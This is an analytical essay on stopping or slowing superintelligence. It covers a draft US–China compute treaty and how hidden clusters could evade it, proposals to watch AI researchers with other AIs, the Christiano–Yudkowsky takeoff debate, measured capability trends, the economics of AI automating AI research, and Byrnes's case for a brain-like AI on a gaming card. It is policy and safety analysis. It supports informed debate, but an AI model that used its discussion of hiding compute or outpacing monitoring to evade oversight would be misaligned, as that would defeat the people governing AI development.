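Forethought doubts that governments could hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows this fast. On the same illustrative curve, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at 10²⁶ FLOP would cut it by a factor of about 190 at 10³², a gain so large that even a crude experiment would reveal it. Larger runs would also make possible new kinds of improvement that nobody can test today. Slowing research would therefore be hardest under the plan that lets compute grow, even though that plan depends on it most, and easiest under a hard cap.

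Alexander argues against a long halt because agreements don't last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If governments did nothing useful during a fifty-year halt, the race would probably restart from the same place. He also assumes China would hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips, and says the AI Futures Project calculated that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks stopping algorithmic progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian.

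In their draft, published before *AI 2040*, Scher and colleagues addressed that work's central idea, that AI systems could do the safety research. They argue that early systems might not be good enough, while stronger ones might be dangerous before the research was finished. Alexander answers that the systems would work in heavily guarded data centres, watched by other AIs. He accepts that this would not contain a superintelligence.

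The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness about how companies train AI but objects that it contains no procedures for making decisions. The plan describes in detail how each country would see the other's chips, but a deal also needs a way to make decisions. The MIRI draft does have such procedures. Every decision by the leading council needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body. This protects both countries, but it also lets either block a lower cap once the thirty days run out.

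### Can anyone enforce it?

The treaty is weakest on medium-sized clusters. According to the proposal, intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and can probably find those with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult. At the speed assumed above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days and one of 10²⁶ in a little over three years. A government that hid a few such clusters could break the cap repeatedly.

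Scher and colleagues propose combining several methods to detect secret research, including sales records, electricity use, legally protected whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be a sign of secret research. But a state running an illegal project would be unlikely to declare its runs, so this check would mainly catch careless violators.

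If a country that had not signed tried to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. The council would review afterwards whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack even without a treaty, and that a treaty gives them other things to try first. That is a reasonable defence of having rules, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war even if a treaty permitted it.

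Inspectors would also need to know what a chip was doing. In a summary of his August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. The draft mostly avoids this problem by regulating training but not inference. It judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously help much with building superintelligence. If a later model could do serious AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked it to do, which the draft considers much more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

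### Freedom of research

A ban on teaching or publishing certain ideas would be a large restriction on science, though the paper argues that it would leave most science alone. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models could continue as long as it did not advance general intelligence. The paper's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The paper notes that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional for private citizens.

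The precedent is not a close match, because governments developed nuclear weapons mostly in secret, whereas much of machine learning is already public and thousands of people outside government understand it. The boundary would also be hard to draw, since a more efficient way to train a translation model might work just as well for a general one. The technical body could move the boundary as methods changed, so a researcher's knowledge of which work was legal might soon be out of date.

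Scher and colleagues answer the charge that this would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes and having several countries control them. Their comparison persuades only people who already think superintelligence is likely soon. Doubters would see a new system for surveilling scientists, set up to prevent something that might not happen anyway.

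### Political prospects

The authors say the political will for their treaty does not exist. Under it, the United States would give up its lead in AI, and investors would take heavy losses. Alexander thinks the American lead gives China a reason to agree, since a country that is behind gains from a treaty that keeps the two level. China's gain makes the treaty harder to sell in Washington.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They estimate that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want every country to join, but that requirement makes the treaty very difficult to achieve.

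MIRI therefore suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and begin counting their own chips. They would then warn each other of major training runs and test ways of checking each other's claims, before negotiating limits. MIRI adds that policies often look politically impossible until a crisis makes them possible. Arms-control treaties have followed a similar path, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably the most successful of them, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. By MIRI's reasoning, a single exception would be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

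Waiting for a crisis also has a drawback, because by then more chips will have spread and governments may have built secret data centres. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon, while AI still depends on large amounts of compute. They are less confident that it would work later, and cite the growing use of inference since o1 as an early sign that this dependence may be changing.

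## Gradual or sudden gains: the Christiano–Yudkowsky debate and AI that does AI research

A treaty takes years to negotiate, so it matters a lot whether governments see dangerous AI coming. Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed in 2008 about whether there would be such warning. In September 2021 Yudkowsky took up the question again with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Deep learning had arrived by then, and they argued mainly about whether its gains would come smoothly or in jumps.

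### The 2021 exchange

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration shared by many groups, and thought the second was more likely. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even in his "slow" takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

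His main reason was that people compete for anything valuable. If a given sum would buy an AI able to take over the world, six months earlier half that sum would have bought an AI that earned enormous profits, and somebody would have spent it. He expected investors to put trillions of dollars into AI before it became dangerous, which would leave few large improvements for one team to find. On this view, the Wright brothers could work almost alone only because the first aeroplanes were worth so little.

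Yudkowsky answered in a running commentary, which MIRI (2021) published with the conversation that followed. He agreed that weaker versions come first but denied that they must have much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world, and that no predecessor of Bitcoin had both nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its business. A team might add the last piece to a general AI, find that it improves with more chips, and give it a hundred times as many. Until then he expected the economy to grow at its usual few per cent, partly because regulation would stop weaker systems from changing it much.

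Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it. He expected AI to double the speed of the whole field at some point, then perhaps again six months later and again three months after that, which is fast but leaves people time to notice. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave this way, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

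The reactor shows that a tiny change in a cause can make an enormous difference to the result, but not how long AI would take to get from 0.999 to 1.001. Christiano's argument depends on how long that takes, since he expected companies to use AI in their research throughout the increase.

Neither view was as extreme as the words "gradual" and "sudden" suggest. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds. Gradual progress can also be quick. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose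 slopes are continuous but steep.

### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

The two men looked for predictions on which they differed and found only one that would soon be tested. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of those contests, and Yudkowsky gave no odds on that.

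Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal should double an observer's trust in Yudkowsky's judgement relative to Christiano's. Without one, relative trust should shift towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under contest rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google announced its own gold-medal result the same month. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano agreed that it should.

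Yudkowsky won, but a factor of two between their forecasts is weak evidence, and Christiano had explained beforehand why the result would say little about takeoff. He had never worked on automated theorem proving. Few people had invested in it, so it wasn't one of the crowded fields in which he expects smooth progress, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He had also said that an AI winning silver would not surprise him, and Google DeepMind's system reached the silver standard in 2024, a year before AI reached gold. Both 2025 models solved five problems and failed on the sixth and hardest, so his 4% prediction held.

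Still, Christiano had written that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on effort and engineering than on gradual scaling. Wei's statement that the method was not specific to mathematics is consistent with that interpretation.

### What the measured trends show

Trends across many tests are better evidence than a single contest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability, from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It judged each curve by how well it predicted later results from earlier ones. Progress had sped up on three measures: Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, a similar index for mathematics, and the length of the tasks that models can complete. A pair of straight lines fit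 best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky expected a new method to break trends, and o1's did. But progress then followed a steeper line rather than exploding, and competitors reached the same line within months, which fits Christiano's view better. Epoch could not pin down the growth rate, however, because several curves that keep accelerating fitted the data nearly as well as the steeper line.

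The index has not visibly risen faster again since. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a rise of about 15 points a year from GPT-5. Three models are a crude sample, but their scores don't look like the start of runaway progress.

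The fourth measure in Epoch's study, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change could go undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may have been slower.

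The task-length measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It records the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In January 2026 METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR says that results above 16 hours, a length the best models reached in the spring of 2026, are unreliable with its present tasks, so the chart would show little difference between a sudden jump and a steady climb beyond that point.

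### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky's original "foom" scenario began with a small program that rewrote its own code. The loop companies now describe starts with a very large trained model. Copies of it write training software, run experiments and look for ways to save compute, and the company uses the results to train the next model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported about the use of AI in their own work. Both companies sell the models concerned, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures. Anthropic says that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a staff survey for its model Claude Mythos Preview, engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that,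 in a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The direction the figures show is probably right, but they do not measure progress in AI. Lines of code measure volume, and a model can write a lot of code that nobody needs. A share can grow a hundredfold only if it began at 1% or less, so OpenAI's figure also shows that the company had been doing very little such work.

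Self-reports are less reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below Anthropic's fourfold figure. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found a smaller effect that outsiders can check. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

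### Can software speed itself up on fixed hardware?

Forethought thinks automated research might keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because better algorithms would make AI systems better at improving algorithms. Working against this, ideas get harder to find, as they have in farming and chip-making, where steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, turned the dispute into a condition that researchers can test. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

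r × s × m > 1

The first term, r, is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Using the older estimate of algorithmic progress, efficiency tripled each year. Research staff and the chips used for experiments also roughly tripled, so r is about 1. The last term, m, is the number of points a model gains on Epoch's index when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (the constant e), and it is about 6.5. The middle term, s, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. Nobody has measured it directly, but the condition shows how large it must be:

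s > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, the paper starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added

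4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

which makes the product about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

In Yudkowsky's analogy, the reactor is below the critical point, but the loop would already amplify progress from growing staff and budgets. Under the paper's assumptions, the long-run multiplier is 1 / (1 − product), which gives 2.5 at 0.6, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal before it could run away, which is roughly the warning period Christiano expected. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly s rises, which the present data can't show.

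### How far to trust the 9%

The paper bases its conclusion on the average value of s, but says that s is probably rising. If AI gave almost no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, s would be 19% a point over those last eight, above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, which give very different results in its formula if research effort still triples each year.

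| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Value of s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, pretraining at small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5×, pretraining at the largest scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3×, the paper's choice | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 10×, all stages of training (Ho, 2026) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With the last estimate, 9% a point is already enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since companies began running so many coding models, which would lower r and raise the threshold again.

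Other corrections make the loop look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work. If that work accounts for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

The most serious objection to a software-only acceleration is that algorithms may need more compute to be worth anything. Much past progress consisted of scale-dependent improvements. In an appendix, the paper gives an extreme version in which

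capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best answer to this, which is that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected larger training runs. With fixed compute, they would have had more reason to look for methods that use it more efficiently, and automated researchers might find those methods quickly. The past record can't rule this out, because AI researchers have never worked for long with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI called for experiments on the question in November 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data that settle it.

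Testing ideas also takes chips, and experiments already use most of OpenAI's research compute. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that 10,000 people use now, each would get a hundredth as much for testing. They might choose their experiments better, but one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive. Another limit is how far the work can be divided among so many researchers, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, adding researchers can't make it more than ten times faster.

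AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two steps in training each use one unit of compute, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the gain is less than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls when it reaches the parts AI cannot yet improve. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check than across the whole economy. It could still spread if such systems found a way to learn other skills from few examples.

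In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. An AI building its own successor would not necessarily accelerate progress, because full automation does not make ideas easier to find.

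### Who would have a fast takeoff now

The early idea that AI could improve itself faster than institutions can react has held up better than the early idea of who would build such an AI. Yudkowsky imagined a few people with a new design and perhaps a thousand processors. The self-improvement loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs a leading model to start from, enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies of it, and more chips for experiments. Only a few companies have all of these, and governments know where those companies are.

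Since companies use new models internally before selling them, the first public sign of a takeoff might be a release that was better than expected from the trend. To detect one earlier, government inspectors would need to see how much compute the company was using for automated research, which companies do not regularly publish.

Money would also speed up the loop, an effect the 2008 debate mostly left out. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Christiano expected this, and in 2021, when the field was spending about $10 billion a year, he imagined trillions of dollars going into AI research. Yudkowsky replied that this was practically impossible under his model of the world. Spending has since moved a long way towards Christiano's figure, as the $500 billion Stargate plan shows. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the software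 loop, since companies have to build data centres and neighbours often object. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

Companies have so far copied one another's methods within months, as Hanson would have expected. But if automated research became self-sustaining, a company that reached that point three months early might make more progress in those months than its rivals had made in years, and they could not catch up just by reading its papers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then turn into large differences in power. Such a lead would be close to the one Yudkowsky predicted in 2008, but a large company with its own data centres would hold it, unless a new paradigm made those data centres unnecessary.

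## Proposals for a new kind of AI that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes, who had argued that learning algorithms improve more slowly than the usual figures suggest, expects a new kind of AI that would need no large data centres. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he defends most of the scenario Yudkowsky put to Hanson, in which a small group with little equipment builds superintelligence with almost no warning to the world. Byrnes works on making brain-like AI safe, and he hopes nobody builds it soon. He guesses that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

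### The argument from the cortex

Byrnes infers from the human brain that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning method that researchers have not yet found. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, does much of the work of seeing, speaking and planning. It contains about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes it starts out more or less random and learns all these skills with one method. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Humans later used the same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had nothing to do with survival on the savannah.

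Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on some of them have no practical use. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would be easy to recognise, because a program built on it could do whatever a cortex does.

Yudkowsky had made the same point about the genome, but he thought researchers were missing about ten insights. Byrnes is looking for one learning method that would acquire its own knowledge, so Hanson's objection that a mind consists mostly of content does little to weaken Byrnes's proposal.

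The brain shows that intelligence is possible with little computing power, but the method it uses may not be simple. One commenter on the post pointed out that the genome has room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. Another doubted that the method is still unknown, citing Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. This commenter added that several newer designs perform about as well as the transformer but not clearly better, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. A third replied that these designs may share a weakness in their overall approach. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle the disagreement.

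### What language models lack

Byrnes attributes nearly all the power of language models to imitation. A model that often sees a remark in a certain context will learn to make it in that context, whereas a person who hears a remark she doesn't understand notices that she is confused and asks about it. He also mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who, without a grammatical language to copy, created a new sign language together. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not invent one. He concludes that imitation brings abilities quickly but takes models little further than what people already know.

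One commenter cited a 2017 experiment in which simulated agents, starting from nothing, developed a simple shared code. Byrnes answered that those agents were not language models and did not learn by imitation, so the result did not contradict him.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious difficulty for Byrnes's argument. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned much of its skill in mathematics from having its answers checked, though it started from a model that had learned by imitation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes early cases of AI systems producing new scientific results, including some in quantum physics. Byrnes says that no amount of reinforcement learning or extra software will take language models to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but he declines to argue for this, his most disputed premise, in the post.

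Byrnes suggests that an AI would have the ability he thinks language models lack if it could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. One commenter objected that very few people could pass this test. Byrnes replied that he had chosen an extreme example to show how far AI could still improve beyond models that answer exam questions at PhD level.

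### Fitting a mind on a gaming card

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of the new kind could run on one graphics card for video games, and that the same card could train it from scratch. For the running cost, he repeated Carlsmith's count of signals between brain cells in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), but with lower figures. With 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals a second through each and one FLOP per signal, the brain does

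10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, has a peak speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit on the speed needed, because a program that uses the brain's method would have far less to do than one that imitates every cell. He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at 3 megahertz. Imitating its circuits perfectly took a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but 1990s PCs running at 25 megahertz could play the same games well enough.

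He gave a 75% chance that one PC with a 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumed that researchers had spent about three years improving the method after it became widely known. Carlsmith had allowed up to 100 FLOP for each signal.

The claim about training depends on a comparison with a person growing up. A 20-year-old engineer's brain has done only about 20 times the calculation it will do in the next year, whereas a large language model needs vastly more calculation to train than to run for a comparable period. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a brain does about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), roughly a three-hundredth of the estimate for training GPT-4. Byrnes expects training to take less than 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the GPT-4 estimate.

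| Hardware, at peak speed | Time for 2 × 10²² FLOP | Time for 6 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 7.6 years | 24 years |
| Ten H100s | 23 days | 10 weeks |

A single card is therefore far too slow for training unless the brain estimate is much too high, as Byrnes suspects. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, which fits the lower figure fairly well. Ten H100s is also fewer than the sixteen that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

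### How much computing the brain does

The disagreement is more about how well a graphics card can process the brain's signals than about how many there are. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepted 10¹⁴ signals a second but noted that a 4090 reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense matrices, which are large blocks of mostly nonzero numbers. Brain signals are sparse, with few synapses active at any moment, so a card would spend much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory.

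Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI hardware, estimated that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because of memory. Byrnes had argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, a thousandth of a bit per synapse. If he understood Cannell correctly, the objection was that packing memory so tightly would require much more calculation to use it. Byrnes answered with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. Processing one token forwards and backwards takes GPT-3 about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses

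0.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹² FLOP

for each thought, ten times as much as GPT-3. So the brain's bulky storage does not seem to save calculation. The reply assumes that one GPT-3 token is comparable to one human thought, which is a loose comparison.

Byrnes later raised his upper limit on human memory to about 100 gigabytes, after someone reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised some 9,000 books. A 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. If the true figure is near the new limit, the mind would no longer fit on one card without using slower memory as well, though Byrnes kept his main estimates.

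The usual methods of control would not work even if Cannell's estimate were right. A thousand gaming cards at the 4090's launch price of $1,600 cost $1.6 million, which many companies and universities could afford, though hobbyists could not. The brain estimate would have to be too low by several more powers of ten before only a few large companies could afford the project.

### Thirty person-years

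Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Once it first does something striking that language models cannot do, he thinks researchers would need zero to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, allows millions of person-years for a similar step. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take zero to two calendar years. A single training run might even go from one to the other in a week.

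Byrnes's model for a sudden takeoff is AlphaZero, which had to reach the level of a skilled human from nothing and then needed very little further design work to go far beyond it. Researchers could also enlarge a brain-like AI, speed it up and copy it. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI good enough to improve itself would already be good at nearly everything.

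Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI. Watching large data centres would help only slightly, and a compute threshold would miss the AI's training runs. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models encourage the researchers he fears most, those who publish small experiments aimed at replacing these models. He guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

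### Replies to the objections

Christiano would say that if a far better method existed, somebody would have found it, since it would be worth so much. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in valuable technologies, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier, and the Riemann Hypothesis as a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered, but suitcase wheels never attracted the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that AI does. Most of that money goes into improving language models, though, so the field Byrnes is discussing is much less crowded than AI as a whole.

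Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. He replies only that he doesn't expect it and that everyone will find out fairly soon. To the suggestion that language models will discover the new method themselves, he answers that they will be useful tools, like earlier programming software, and that he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery. He overlooks that if an AI had to match good human researchers before it could find the method, the world would already have changed a great deal and governments would have had years to react.

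Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the most detailed criticism in the comments. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, and expects companies to combine them with language models and run them on their largest clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. He adds that the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide but still took many years to develop.

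Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with board games. He estimates that going from a skilled human player of Go to a strongly superhuman program takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes suggested that language models resemble the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were good but limited, and that the new paradigm resembles AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answered that, by this analogy, language models would automate much human work before the new paradigm arrived, and the new paradigm would then need huge amounts of compute to beat the best people. That seems right, since AlphaZero, one of those successors, used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate its practice games. This makes it a weak precedent for AI on a gaming card.

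Another objection, from a commenter, was that evolution improves a design in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so each part of the brain's method should bring some benefit as researchers find it. Someone replied that an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly answered that the earlier parts would only produce systems worse than existing ones.

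Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's full scenario at about 3%. He defined it as a small team with fewer than 32 H100s going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. He gave 10% to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also thought the enormous investment in AI was twice as likely if takeoff is gradual as if it is sudden. That evidence should move someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff only to 82%.

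### Companies looking for another method

Several well-known researchers agree with Byrnes that language models are missing something, and have started or joined companies to find it.

| Researcher | Company | Approach | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Advanced Machine Intelligence | Learning how the world works from video and sensors | about $1 billion, 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Not disclosed | $3 billion, 2024–2025 |
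| David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | about $1 billion, 2026 |
| Richard Sutton | Keen Technologies | Continual learning from experience | $20 million, 2022 |
| François Chollet | Ndea | Searching for short programs, guided by neural networks | not disclosed |

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that predicting words can't teach a system what its actions will do. He wants a "world model", which predicts what happens next in an abstract summary of a scene and ignores details such as the exact movement of leaves. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. When it controlled robot arms in new rooms, they succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time, a useful result in robotics but far from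 general AI.

Sutskever says today's models generalise much worse than people do. In his November 2025 interview he said he had ideas about why, but would not discuss them. He argued that a search for ideas does not need the largest cluster, because researchers built AlexNet on two chips and tested the transformer on no more than 64. His company had released no product and published no results by then.

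Silver led DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argued that AI systems are using up what they can learn from human data and should learn mostly from their own actions. His record is the best evidence for this approach, but games have clear rules and a definite winner, and a program can play millions of them in simulation.

In his September 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to predict what people would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that they have no real goal, so they get no feedback while in use on whether they did the right thing. He suggested that they could become another example of his bitter lesson, because they depend on human knowledge and might be overtaken by systems that learn from experience. But he still expects the better method to make good use of more compute.

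Of the companies in the table with known budgets, only Keen is a small company with a small budget. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its peak, a billion dollars buys about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for more than 25 runs the size of GPT-4's. Testing an idea that runs on a gaming card doesn't require that much money. Safe Superintelligence had only about 20 employees in 2025, so it resembles the small secret group of the early scenarios, but with a very large budget. These companies' funding is still tiny beside the $500 billion plan for Stargate, and a new idea would help them compete with firms that have far more chips. If one of them succeeds, the most likely result is a new method that gets more out of a large budget.

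### Tiny models and the ARC puzzles

Chollet has a different complaint about language models. In 2019 he defined general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and published a set of puzzles to measure it, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid within two attempts. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

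That year very small networks did surprisingly well on both sets. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million weights. The network keeps a draft answer and hidden intermediate results. It updates the intermediate results six times, then uses them to revise the draft. It repeats this process three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. During training, the algorithm compares the draft with the correct answer after every round. Reusing the same two layers makes the network behave like one with hundreds of layers.

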